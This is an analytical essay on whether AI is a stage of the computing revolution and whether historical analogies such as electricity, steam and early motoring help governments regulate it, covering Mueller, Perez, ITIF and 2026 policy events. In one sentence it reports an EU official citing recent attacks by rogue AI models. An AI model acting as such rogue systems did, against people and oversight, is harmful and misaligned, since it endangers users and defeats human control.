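# AI as part of the computing revolution: do historical analogies help or mislead public policy?

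## What does it mean to call AI part of the computing revolution?

The computing revolution is the spread of electronic computers, software and networks through work, government and private life since the mid-twentieth century. Many economists, executives and officials regard artificial intelligence (AI) as its latest stage. Others compare AI with older technologies, most often electricity, and draw policy lessons from their history. Governments now cite such comparisons when they decide how to regulate AI, although people who accept the same comparison can disagree about what follows from it.

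On 2 September 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, spoke in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to technology and trade ministers from the G20 group of large economies. He first admitted that he was "biased, trying to talk my book", as quoted in Grabien's *A Country Rejecting Artificial Intelligence Would Be Similar to Rejecting Electricity*. He then told them that for a country to refuse AI would be about as bad an idea as refusing electricity was more than a hundred years ago.

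Altman insisted that countries use AI, but he did not ask governments to leave the industry alone. According to Infobae's report of the session, *Altman dijo que usar la IA “no es negociable”* (2026), he was content for each country to choose its own rules and to build data centres or rent them abroad. But "You have to use it," he said, as quoted in IANS's *Rejecting AI like rejecting electricity* (2026). He granted that electricity had taken time to make safe, and he expected some things to go very wrong in cybersecurity unless people acted with urgency. He also compared AI to fire, which he said burned whole cities before worry drove people to learn how to handle it. He called the US government's voluntary review of OpenAI's next model a "productive process", as reported in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

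Twelve days later, in *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?*, Jennie Ridyard (2026) accepted the comparison but concluded that if AI is the new electricity, strict regulation is vital. Writing in The Citizen, a South African newspaper, she pointed out that electricity came with rules for generating, installing and using it, trained electricians, circuit breakers, and a compliance certificate for anyone selling a house.

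The two conclusions are compatible, since a country can bring electricity to every house and also inspect the wiring. Altman and Ridyard each drew on a different part of the history, and others have drawn on still other parts. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that fill AI data centres, urged the same ministers to treat AI like roads, electricity and the internet and to build the infrastructure for it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders urge G20 to embrace AI despite risks*. In Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Altman used electricity as a business model, saying people would buy intelligence from OpenAI on a meter. A decade earlier, Brundage and Bryson (2016) had warned in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* that electricity took many decades to reach some markets, and that over a billion people still lacked it when they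 wrote. They inferred that private firms would leave gaps in the diffusion of AI (its spread through firms, households and public bodies after its invention), and that governments should help to fill them.

### Terms

Researchers define AI in various ways. Brundage and Bryson define intelligence as the capacity to respond with appropriate behaviour to changes and opportunities in one's surroundings, and they count as AI any artefact that carries out part of that process, whether perceiving, reasoning or acting. This definition covers the route planner in a phone as well as a chatbot. Counting more of the older and simpler systems, such as the route planner, makes AI look more like ordinary computing.

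Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules written out by a programmer. This process, called training, produces a model by adjusting a large set of numbers that shape its behaviour. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time, such as OpenAI's Astra, which was under government review when Altman spoke.

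An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Computer scientists can use "agent" much more broadly, and Brundage and Bryson apply it to anything that creates change, even a chemical catalyst. To illustrate what he thinks AI agents can do, Altman told the ministers that with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, work that once took a start-up three months now probably takes about 17 minutes. His company sells the tool, Infobae reported no measurement behind the estimate, and it concerns the kind of work that AI does best.

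Economists use the term general-purpose technology for inventions such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who set out the idea in the 1990s, gave three criteria:

- Pervasiveness: many sectors of the economy use the technology as an input.
- Scope for improvement: the technology keeps getting better, and usually cheaper, for a long time after its invention.
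- Innovational complementarities: advances in the technology make research and invention more productive in the sectors that use it, and their inventions in turn raise the demand for further advances.

The last criterion separates a general-purpose technology from a merely popular product. Nearly everyone uses zips, but a better zip does not lead manufacturers to redesign their factories. All three criteria concern economic use, not how dangerous a technology is or how easily people can control it.

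### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who calls AI part of the computing revolution, or the new electricity, may be making any of three claims:

- The genealogical claim: AI descends from computing.
- The predictive claim: AI will affect the economy as earlier general-purpose technologies did.
- The prescriptive claim: governments should govern AI as they governed those technologies.

Good evidence supports the genealogical claim. AI runs on computers, and Brundage and Bryson pointed out in 2016 that the neural networks and reinforcement learning then attracting excitement had been in research and products for decades. They attributed the recent acceleration to better hardware, larger datasets, improved algorithms and heavy corporate investment. The stronger continuity claim is that AI is a stage of the computing revolution, not just a development that resembles it. Milton Mueller, a scholar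 of internet governance, and Carlota Perez, an economic historian of technological revolutions, argue for this claim on different grounds.

AI's descent from earlier computers is not enough to predict its effects. The pocket calculator and the internet both descend from early computers, and their effects on the economy differ enormously. Anyone who predicts from ancestry has to specify which features AI has inherited and give reasons to think that those features produced the effects in question. A descendant can also have features that its ancestors lacked. Brundage and Bryson, who stress AI's likeness to computing, add that it extends automation beyond structured and predictable settings, and that it acts partly independently and in ways that are hard to foresee in detail. The predictive claim also doesn't require descent. Altman uses the example of electricity, from which AI does not descend,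 to predict that within a decade people will expect AI everywhere and hardly talk about it.

A correct prediction about AI's effects also doesn't settle how to regulate it. Even if AI spreads and raises productivity exactly as electricity did, a government would still need to know whether the old rules were good ones, and often there was no single set of old rules to copy. Marc Andreessen, an investor and a member of Meta's board, has likened resistance to AI to Britain's nineteenth-century "red flag" laws, under which a man carrying a flag had to walk ahead of a vehicle. The history in Crooked Timber's *The red flag (not that one)* (2026) makes that comparison a poor fit. Parliament passed those laws for steam traction engines, which frightened horses, and dropped the flag requirement in 1878, before Karl Benz had built a petrol car. When it repealed the rest in 1896, it set a speed limit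 of 14 miles per hour, soon raised to 20. It abolished speed limits in 1931, then imposed a limit of 30 miles per hour in built-up areas in 1935. A proposal to govern AI as we governed the car could mean any of these policies.

People who agree on the first two claims disagree about the third. Brundage and Bryson held that AI resembles computing and is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and they recommended a new federal commission to oversee it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, also wants governments to learn from earlier technologies. He told the Chapel Hill meeting that governments should not treat each new technology as a "first-of-its-kind policy problem", according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026), and advised against writing entirely new regulations for AI.

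### The parts of an analogy

The predictive and prescriptive claims usually rest on a historical analogy, an inference that AI will behave like an earlier technology, or that governments should treat it like one, because the two are alike in some respects. The inference has four parts: the earlier technology (the source case), the features it shares with AI, another feature of the source case that the speaker expects or recommends for AI (the inferred feature), and a reason to think that the shared features bring the inferred one with them. Speakers seldom state that reason, but without it a long list of similarities proves nothing, because any two technologies are alike in countless ways.

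Altman compares AI to electricity. The feature they share is that every person and business has a use for them, and he infers that refusing AI would be a grave mistake. His unstated reason is presumably that a country without an input everyone else uses will fall behind in nearly everything it makes. That is plausible, and it supports adoption, but it does not support any particular view of safety rules. Ridyard starts from another shared feature, hazard. Her reason would be that householders cannot judge whether a dangerous supply is safe, so somebody qualified has to. Her argument is strongest against anyone who wants the prestige of comparing AI to electricity but does not want AI inspected. It does not establish which rules AI needs, because a circuit breaker guards against a current that follows known physical laws, and no equally settled science describes how an AI agent will act.

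The lesson also depends on which earlier technology AI is compared to. In July 2025 Altman told a banking conference that he knew of no precedent for what AI was doing to the cost of work at a computer, but he still compared AI to earlier technology. His favourite comparison in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025) is the transistor, the electronic switch from which engineers build chips. The transistor was hard to discover, improved steadily for decades, and ended up in so many products that hardly anyone now speaks of transistor companies. He expected AI companies to fade from view in the same way. A company that sold AI by the unit, as utilities sell electricity, would have a quite different future. Electricity suppliers have remained visible, and in many countries a public regulator limits what they may charge.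 A politician who sees OpenAI as a component maker will worry about competition and exports, while one who sees it as a utility will think about prices and guaranteed supply.

Altman said in passing that AI could at some point invent its own next versions. Neither source case has this feature; transistors, for example, never designed better transistors without human help. Whether this difference undermines the analogy depends on what one concludes from it. The difference matters little for predicting that AI will end up inside most products, but a great deal for predicting how fast AI will improve. Philosophers have developed tests for deciding which differences matter.

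### What turns on the comparison

The comparison bears on at least three practical choices. One is whether to regulate the uses of AI or the models themselves. A hospital that uses AI to read scans already answers to health regulators, and a bank that uses it to approve loans answers to financial ones. In *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), the statement from their meeting in Chapel Hill, G20 ministers aim to apply such sector rules where appropriate and to keep new regulation for "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address. They present this as a lesson of history and, in the preamble, recommend studying how "mature technologies evolved under prior policy frameworks". The approach makes sense where the harm depends mainly on how people use the technology. But at the same meeting, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called for safety tests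 of AI systems, Insurance Journal reported. Such tests can examine what a model can do before anyone puts it to a particular use. The American review of Astra took a similar approach, and it came after OpenAI had rated the model "critical" on its own scale of cyber capability. The comparison with electricity doesn't settle which approach to choose, since governments regulate both power stations and bathroom sockets.

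Governments must also decide whether to rely on existing bodies or create new ones. Brundage and Bryson thought that American expertise in AI was too thin and too scattered, and cited the investigation of sudden acceleration in Toyota cars, for which the Department of Transportation had to call in NASA. They read the history of earlier technologies as showing that new agencies can usefully gather expertise and clarify responsibilities. The G20 ministers drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same kind of history. Maggie Eastland, in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, describes their non-binding text as advice to avoid new regulators for AI. The ministers' wording is milder. They ask governments to rely on existing legal frameworks "where possible", which still leans against creating new regulators.

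People disagree most about whether to act before harm occurs or after. Huang argued for light-touch regulation, in which industry leads and governments regulate only "practical and actual harm", not hypothetical harm. Some harms may already meet that standard. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, told Eastland after the meeting that governments should prepare together for new threats, including the recent attacks by rogue AI models.

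David Collingridge described the difficulty of timing, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people could easily change its course, but they do not yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, firms have invested, users depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. British motoring followed much the same pattern. In 1896, according to Crooked Timber's figures, England had at most a few dozen cars, and almost any rule would have been easy to impose. In 1934, when barely a tenth of households owned a car, cars killed more than 7,000 people. Many well-off drivers had long ignored the speed limits before Parliament scrapped them. Late control was still possible. The police enforced the new speed limit of 1935 with unmarked cars and more than 75,000 fines in its first calendar year, and deaths fell by more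 than 10 per cent in the first year. But the evidence on which Parliament acted consisted largely of pedestrian and cyclist deaths.

In 2015 Hassabis told the BBC that it was much too early to think about AI regulation. Brundage and Bryson replied that policy can matter most in the early stages of a technology, and that it includes funding, standards and training as well as restrictions. In 2026 Hassabis asked the G20 for safety tests.

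Historical analogies appeal to governments facing this dilemma because they seem to show a technology's effects in advance. If AI is a stage of computing, officials have some eighty years of evidence about its effects and can choose their rules early with some confidence. But if AI differs from computing in the features that cause harm, the same evidence could lead them to wait for familiar problems while unfamiliar ones take hold.

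## What is the case that AI is a continuation of computing?

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, denies that AI is a separate technology. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he rejected "AI" as a name for something governments could govern and described the systems called AI as outgrowths of computing. He conceded that the claim that AI doesn't exist might seem exaggerated. The slightly milder journal version, *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025), treats AI as a varied set of machine learning applications that run on a worldwide system of distributed computing, in which many computers share work over networks.

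Mueller came to AI from telecommunications. He told Hendrix (2025), in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, that he began by following the liberalisation of the 1980s, when governments broke up or privatised telephone monopolies. He ranked that change with the move from feudalism to capitalism. He now runs the Internet Governance Project, an advocacy and policy analysis group, and judges AI proposals largely by how much power they would give to states.

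### Mueller's argument

Mueller starts from what he calls the digital ecosystem of computing devices, networks, data and software. A chatbot needs all four. Its developer collects text over the internet, runs training software on thousands of chips, and sends answers to users through the same networks that carry their email. Mueller argues that AI advanced as these components did, so its progress is part of theirs.

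He also argues that people knew from the 1940s that machine learning and automatic control were latent in computing, and that primitive forms of AI appeared with the first digital computers. The historical record supports him. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of a network of neurons in 1943, and in the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a draughts program that improved with practice.

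The claim that matters most for policy is that the problems people blame on AI are older than today's AI. Mueller's 2025 article uses three short case studies to show that large machine learning applications have run on the internet since its rise and provoked the same public concerns. In AI lab TL;DR's *Why Regulating AI Misses the Point*, a podcast episode about the article, he discussed the search engines of the 1990s. Their robots scanned websites according to a program, and he counts them as an early form of AI. Users already complained about biased results then, and by 1995 people had noticed that some of what they found online was untrue. He suggested replacing "AI" with "computing" whenever someone says that AI is causing a problem, to see whether the sentence makes just as much sense.

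Mueller concludes that if AI shares its components, origins and problems with the rest of the digital ecosystem, nobody can draw a clear line between governing AI and governing everything digital. He matched five recent proposals to govern AI to the components they would affect. He found that authority over what AI can do would require control of data, computing power, networks and software together, or "total control of distributed computing". He expects such control to damage free expression, competition and the freedom to try out new uses of computers. He also expects it to concentrate power to an extraordinary degree, and warns its advocates that it could backfire on them.

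Mueller does want to regulate particular applications of AI. If police misuse facial recognition, he would regulate police practice and leave the technology alone. A medical diagnosis system would need different rules because it can fail in different ways.

### Perez and the revolution of 1971

Carlota Perez makes the continuity claim as an economic historian, and she is less interested in AI's components than in the rhythm of investment. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) she described five technological revolutions. She dated each from an event that showed investors and engineers what had become possible:

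- 1771: Richard Arkwright's water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in England
- 1829: the trials of the Rocket steam locomotive
- 1875: Andrew Carnegie's steelworks near Pittsburgh
- 1908: the Ford Model T
- 1971: Intel's first microprocessor, which put the processor of a computer on a single chip

Each revolution lasts roughly half a century and has two periods. In the first, installation, financiers invest heavily in the new industries and their infrastructure, often well ahead of demand, until a bubble forms and bursts. A turning point follows, frequently a recession, when political choices help determine who will share in the gains. In the second period, deployment, the technology spreads through the rest of the economy and older industries reorganise around it. Perez places the dotcom boom of the late 1990s in the installation period of the revolution that began in 1971.

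For Perez, a technological revolution requires a cluster of related technologies with a newly cheap input, a new infrastructure, and new common sense about how to organise a business, so a single invention isn't enough. In a 2024 essay, she described AI as a major development within the revolution that began with the microprocessor, since AI depends on powerful chips, computers and the internet.

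AI's dependence on earlier computing technology does not alone settle whether it belongs to the same revolution. The microprocessor depended on electricity and the transistor, which came out of earlier revolutions, yet Perez counts it as the start of a new one. Her theory allows a technology to mature within one revolution before starting the next. In her account, a new revolution began in 1971 because handling information started to get drastically cheaper. On this reasoning, AI belongs to the same revolution if it chiefly makes information processing cheaper still. It might begin another if it made something different cheap, such as skilled judgement, and we can't tell which it will do from its components. Timing doesn't help much either. If a revolution lasts about half a century, the one that began in 1971 would have ended around 2021, so today's AI could be a late product of that revolution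 or an early product of the next. Five past revolutions are also too few to establish the timing.

Perez and Mueller draw different lessons for government. In Perez's account, the gains from a boom were shared most widely when states rebuilt their institutions around a technology. After the Second World War, for instance, governments supported mass production with welfare states and cheap credit for houses. She therefore favours an active state in the deployment period. Accepting where she places AI in the computing revolution gives an official no reason to conclude that industry should lead.

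### ITIF's evolutionary version

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a Washington think tank that argues for policies that favour innovation and receives some of its funding from technology companies. ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* replies to people who regard AI as unique. ITIF argues that, over two centuries, great technologies did not bring lasting mass unemployment or social collapse. That record would not be very reassuring if AI were unlike any of them, so ITIF tries to show that AI resembles earlier technologies.

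The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) traces steady progress in digital technology from the binary logic of the 1930s through mainframes, personal computers, the internet and cloud computing to AI. It finds the same gradual development in AI's methods. Alan Turing stressed the potential of algorithms in the 1930s. Useful expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from specialists, followed in the 1980s, and in the 1990s researchers moved from such rules to statistics and probability. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a top player of the board game Go. ITIF attributes the latest systems to internet data, greater processing power and cheap cloud storage, and says they needed no fundamental breakthrough. It considers AI's risks real but expects evolving rules and practices to keep them manageable for the foreseeable future.

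The outline is sound, but ITIF leaves out the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that underlies nearly all of today's chatbots. Whether it was a breakthrough or a refinement, it was more than extra data and computing power. ITIF's doubt that AI will match electricity is less well founded. ITIF credits electricity with refrigerators, television, telecommunications and computers. By that standard, anything AI achieves is also an achievement of electricity, so AI could never surpass it.

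Methods that improve gradually can also have abrupt effects. Go programs improved for decades but were no threat to professionals until AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol five months later. ITIF's best answer is that an economy differs from a game, because a superior program changes little until firms have learned to use it. The economic record of earlier general-purpose technologies gives this answer some support. ITIF also observes that people must still oversee AI in almost every complex field, but that depends on how well the systems perform now. It could stop being true even if ITIF is right that AI developed from earlier computing.

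### Written and trained software

AI is closest to earlier computing in what it is built from and runs on. Developers train frontier models on graphics chips, which engineers first designed to draw video game scenes. The models learn from text that people put online for other purposes, and they reach users through ordinary networks and data centres. Even the basic method of learning from examples is old, and junk-mail filters used it before today's models did.

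A programmer could write the filter by hand, with a rule such as "block any message that contains the words *free money*". Alternatively, she could use a procedure that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised in the 1950s for a machine called the perceptron. The program gives every word a weight, starting at zero. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is above zero. After each message a person supplies the right answer, and the program corrects itself by the rule

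new weight = old weight + (right answer − program's answer)

for each word in the message, where 1 stands for "junk" and 0 for "not junk".

Suppose the first message reads "free money" and is junk. The total is 0, so the program answers 0 and lets it through. The right answer was 1, so the weights of "free" and "money" both rise to 1. The next message, "are you free for lunch", is not junk, but its total is 1, so the program blocks it and each of its five words loses 1. "Free" is now back at 0 and "money" is still at 1, so the program will block "free money" but no longer treats "free" as a sign of junk. Nobody wrote the rule that "money" is a better sign of junk than "free"; it came from applying the programmer's correction procedure to the two messages.

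Developers of a modern language model use a more powerful form of the same idea:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w is the list of all the weights, L(w) measures the model's error on a batch of examples, ∇L(w) is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Each step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. At first the examples are passages of text, and the model predicts each next fragment of a word. If it gave the correct fragment a probability p, its error is −ln p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred, so the error is largest when the model is confidently wrong. Afterwards developers train the model further on good answers, people's ratings and tasks that a computer can mark.

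A frontier model differs from the filter partly in size. GLM 5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in 2026, has 744 billion of these adjustable numbers, now called parameters. A programmer who finds that a hand-written filter blocks her mother's letters can look for the responsible line and delete it, but a large trained model has no such line. Researchers can sometimes trace a behaviour to particular groups of parameters, but developers mostly learn what a model does by testing it. To fix a fault, they usually train the model further or add a separate filter, and either can change its behaviour elsewhere. No specification lists everything the model can do, so people may discover abilities or faults after its release.

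A frontier model also does many jobs with one set of parameters, whereas a search engine in 1998 only searched. One model can now translate a letter, draft a contract and write a program. If a hospital and a bank both use it, the same fault may affect both in the same week.

Supporters of the continuity claim can answer both points. Trained software was in ordinary use long before chatbots. In the 1990s, banks used neural networks to read the figures on cheques. Nobody fully understands a large operating system either, though people wrote every line of it. General-purpose computers were meant to do many jobs from the start, and one spreadsheet program has served both hospitals and banks for decades. These are good answers to the view that training ended the computing revolution, but they don't show that the old safeguards will work equally well. The user of a spreadsheet specifies the calculation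 and can check the formula, while someone who asks a model for a contract leaves most of the decisions to the model.

### Shared components and shared effects

Mueller's four components describe AI correctly, but they are no more useful for predicting its effects than its history is, because the same chips and networks can be used to run a video game or guide a missile.

His substitution test has the same weakness. A broader word will nearly always fit where a narrower one did. "Explosives destroyed the bridge" is still true if we replace "explosives" with "chemistry", and ammonium nitrate, a common ingredient in explosives, is also a fertilizer. But governments license explosives separately because they pose dangers that the rest of chemistry doesn't. The test can expose a lazy complaint about AI, such as one about false information that applies to any website, but it can't show that nothing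 within computing needs its own rules.

Mueller could reply that his case rests mainly on the record of past problems, which doesn't depend on the components. If every worry about AI already arose with search engines and social networks, then anyone who claims that AI is different should have to name a new feature and the harm it does. That is a fair demand, but a record of past problems cannot rule out a new one. Accidents caused by AI agents are the obvious candidates.

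He and his colleagues answer the largest of these fears with arguments separate from their work on computing. One concerns artificial general intelligence, a supposed AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls it an "illusion" that distorts and distracts digital governance. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) says the group has also published research against the idea that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, will produce an autonomous and all-powerful machine. Even if both arguments succeed, an AI system can do unfamiliar kinds of harm without being all-powerful.

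Others agree that AI is computing but reach the opposite conclusion about policy. CircleID's *How the AI Computing Paradigm Is Deconstructing Internet Governance* presents AI as a new computing paradigm and argues that its mobility and autonomous decisions have begun to undermine the foundations of the past thirty years of internet governance.

### Old problems and old remedies

Existing remedies still work for some old problems. In many countries, a lender that turns down applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk or a model makes the decision. Mueller's preference for rules about applications of AI suits such cases well. Other problems have grown so much that the existing remedies are no longer adequate.

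For example, people have looked for flaws in software, to repair or exploit them, for as long as there has been software. On 2 June 2026 the US government issued an executive order under which companies could let federal agencies examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) attributes the order to the ability of Anthropic's model Mythos to find such flaws. The project grants that this ability poses real risks, but adds that every user of software faces them, not only the government.

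A company that can repair 10 flaws a month keeps up if outsiders find 8 a month. If they use AI and find 80, its backlog grows by 70 a month, even though the flaws are the same kind as before. A rule that gave the company three months to repair a flaw before anyone published it would work well in the first case but fail in the second.

Mueller's side can reasonably reply that the company can use the same AI to find and repair its own flaws, and that any help it needs belongs to cybersecurity policy, which existed long before chatbots. But then the outcome depends on whether defenders get the tool before attackers do. Somebody has to decide who may use a new model and when, which is a decision about the model even if the reasons for it come from cybersecurity.

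In the podcast, Mueller said that as a historian of technology he saw no sense in trying to regulate technology in advance to prevent all harm. No government could meet that standard. Drug regulators require trials before sale and still miss some side effects, but few people think that makes the trials pointless. The project reports that the US government considered comparable rules for AI before it settled on voluntary review. Mueller could answer that doctors can test a drug against its stated purpose, while a general model has thousands of uses. That range of uses does make testing difficult, but it also distinguishes a frontier model from the single-purpose applications that he would rather regulate.

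### Whether governing AI means governing everything

Mueller's objection about total control applies most strongly to attempts to keep a capability from everyone. Less ambitious aims may need less control. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) recommended governing AI through one component, the specialised chips that frontier developers buy in huge numbers. The group included Miles Brundage, who had proposed a federal AI commission with Bryson in 2016. The group argued that these chips are physical goods that officials can count, and that very few firms can make them. They acknowledged that badly designed controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power. The Internet Governance Project has replied that American controls on chip exports seem to have strengthened China's efforts to supply itself.

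Events in the summer of 2026 supported both sides. On 12 June the US Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the department lifted the restriction on 30 June. The department had stopped the use of two models without taking charge of the world's data, networks and software, which shows that a state can control some AI with a fairly narrow power. But a rule about foreigners had also shut out every American customer. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which the Internet Governance Project calls the largest open-weight model in the world. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, and no government can recall all the copies once it is released. Mueller had made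 the same point to Hendrix about DeepSeek, another Chinese model, saying that people can copy it even in a country that says it doesn't want it. Explosives are easier to govern in this respect because they can't be copied like files.

A worldwide pause in AI development would need far more control than the Commerce Department used. The Internet Governance Project reports that on 4 June Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. The project answered with a passage from Mueller's article. Mueller had written that every government and every firm in the computer industry would have to comply, and that the great powers would neither trust one another to stop nor open their best systems to foreign inspectors. If a large state broke the agreement, the others could not force it to comply. A working pause would involve surveillance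 of computing everywhere. Anthropic had promised research into how a credible pause might work. The project replied that rival states can know what they ought to build and still refuse to commit to it, citing its own attempts to promote a neutral international body for attributing cyberattacks.

This is a serious objection to a pause, but most of it doesn't depend on whether AI is a form of computing. Rival states would have the same reasons to cheat on a moratorium if AI were an entirely new invention. The continuity claim matters more to the warning about surveillance, because the chips and data centres that inspectors would have to watch also do ordinary work. The project also has a precedent for that warning. In the 1970s the US government began to treat encryption as a weapon, and for decades tried to keep strong encryption from civilians to preserve its own ability to spy.

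In its August post, the project contrasts two stories about AI, one of a technology that might escape control and one of a race with China, and points out that they imply contradictory government policies. It prefers a third, in which digital technology keeps spreading, subject to market discipline, and AI is one of its many forms. It concludes that "AI governance is, after all, just like Internet governance." In the Internet Governance Forum's *Bridging Internet and AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025), a workshop record, a speaker questioned this comparison because very few companies can train the leading models and users cannot see how they do it, which the speaker said was the opposite of the early internet's philosophy. The project can cite Chinese open-weight models as evidence of competition. It could add that computing has had dominant firms before and that national telephone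 monopolies eventually ended.

Even if the likeness holds, governing the internet involved creating a new institution as well as using existing ones. Mueller told Hendrix that the Clinton administration wanted neither national regulation nor a treaty organisation for the internet, so it left the people who ran and used it to create a non-profit corporation. ICANN was founded in 1998 to manage the internet's names and numbers. By his account, it avoided real accountability for years. He said its board delayed elections, isolated the critics who won seats, and then abolished the elections, while the US government kept final authority until reforms allowed it to withdraw. Mueller still regards the founding of ICANN as an underrated achievement. The G20 ministers, who also wanted to learn from earlier technologies, advised governments to rely on existing legal frameworks where possible. Asked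 what should govern digital technology now, Mueller said he did not know where a better balance between markets and regulation would come from, but that it would not be the nation state.

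## What do steam, electricity and computers show about how technologies take hold?

People who expect AI to change the economy slowly often cite the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer. Each was in use for decades before it made much difference to productivity, the amount an economy produces from its workers and equipment. Economic historians have measured these delays and learned a good deal about their causes, but they disagree about whether the three cases show a general pattern.

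### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam added almost nothing to British growth until about 1830, according to estimates in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003).

Crafts used growth accounting, a method that divides the growth of output per worker among its sources. For steam engines in factories and mines, the calculation is:

steam's contribution = (engines' share of national income × growth of steam power per worker) + yearly saving from cheaper steam power

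The part in brackets is the gain from having more engines, and the rest is the gain from better ones. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, steam power per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year and engines earned about 2.2 per cent of national income, so the extra engines raised output per worker by roughly 0.09 per cent a year. The real cost of running one horsepower for a year fell from £7.9 to £4.0 over the same period. British industry had 9.66 million steam horsepower by the end of it, so cheaper power was saving about £38 million a year, or 1.84 per cent of national output. Spread over 40 years, that saving adds 0.05 per cent a year, which brings steam's total contribution to 0.14 per cent a year.

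Railways, which ran on steam, added to this. Crafts's combined figure for engines and railways is 0.01 per cent a year from 1760 to 1800, 0.02 from 1800 to 1830 and 0.20 from 1830 to 1850. It peaks at 0.38 between 1850 and 1870, then falls to 0.21. Even at the peak rate, steam would have taken twenty years to raise output per worker by 8 per cent. These estimates leave out spillovers, the gains that other industries make from a technology without paying for them. For instance, steadier engines may have helped factories grow and cluster after 1850. Crafts thinks counting such gains would strengthen his conclusion, because historians have found few of them before 1850.

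Steam power spread slowly, mainly because the early engines were inefficient. Before Watt, an engine burned about 30 pounds of coal to do work that a Watt engine did with 12.5. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds by the mid-nineteenth century and 2 by the early twentieth. But they needed better boilers, and they were not economical in textile mills until the 1840s. Until then, water power was often cheaper. In 1830, steam engines and waterwheels each supplied British industry with 160,000 horsepower. In 1870, mines and cotton mills still used almost half of all steam power, and farms used hardly any.

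AI need not go through a similar delay. The delay came from slow improvement in the engines themselves, so a technology that improves quickly could avoid it. Electricity is a better test of whether a good technology can still be slow to bring benefits, because factory owners could buy efficient motors long before most of them gained much from electric power.

### Electricity

Thomas Edison began selling electricity from central power stations in the early 1880s, and in 1885 his former employee Frank Sprague introduced the first reliable electric motors of more than one horsepower. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used the history of dynamos (electric generators) and motors to argue that economists had lost patience with computers too soon. He found that electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the power driving machinery in American factories in 1899, and took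 about two more decades to reach half. The fuller series below comes from David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, except for the 1919 and 1929 figures, which come from David and Wright (2003), *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*.

| Year | Electric share of power driving machinery in US factories |
|---|---|
| 1889 | well under 0.5% |
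| 1899 | about 5% |
| 1904 | about 11% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

A factory could replace its steam engine with an electric motor without changing much else. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the typical factory of the steam age. One engine turned metal shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts whether or not that suited the work. All the shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were running. If the engine broke, the whole factory could stop.

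Factory owners electrified this arrangement in stages:

1. **Line shaft drive.** The owner replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms.
2. **Group drive.** The owner divided the machines into groups and gave each group a short shaft with its own motor.
3. **Unit drive.** The owner put a motor on each machine and removed the shafts.

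Most of the benefit came with unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Managers could arrange machines in the order materials passed through them and alter one department without stopping the others. Ceilings no longer had to support heavy shafting, so builders could put up lighter, single-storey factories. These changes mattered more than the energy savings, which had been the obvious reason to buy a motor.

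David and Wright attribute the long wait for unit drive largely to the fact that the old factories still worked. Owners had little reason to scrap a sound building full of shafts, and many just added motors to their existing equipment. The supply of electricity also had to improve. By David's figures, the real price of electricity fell by only 1.3 per cent a year between 1892 and 1902, but by 10 per cent a year between 1912 and 1920, as power companies built large stations and linked them into regional networks. The companies could build those networks only after a political change freed them from regulation by individual towns.

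The results appeared in the 1920s in total factor productivity, which measures output relative to labour and capital combined. In American manufacturing, it grew by 0.2 per cent a year between 1909 and 1919 and by 5.3 per cent a year over the next decade. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so the acceleration probably had a common cause.

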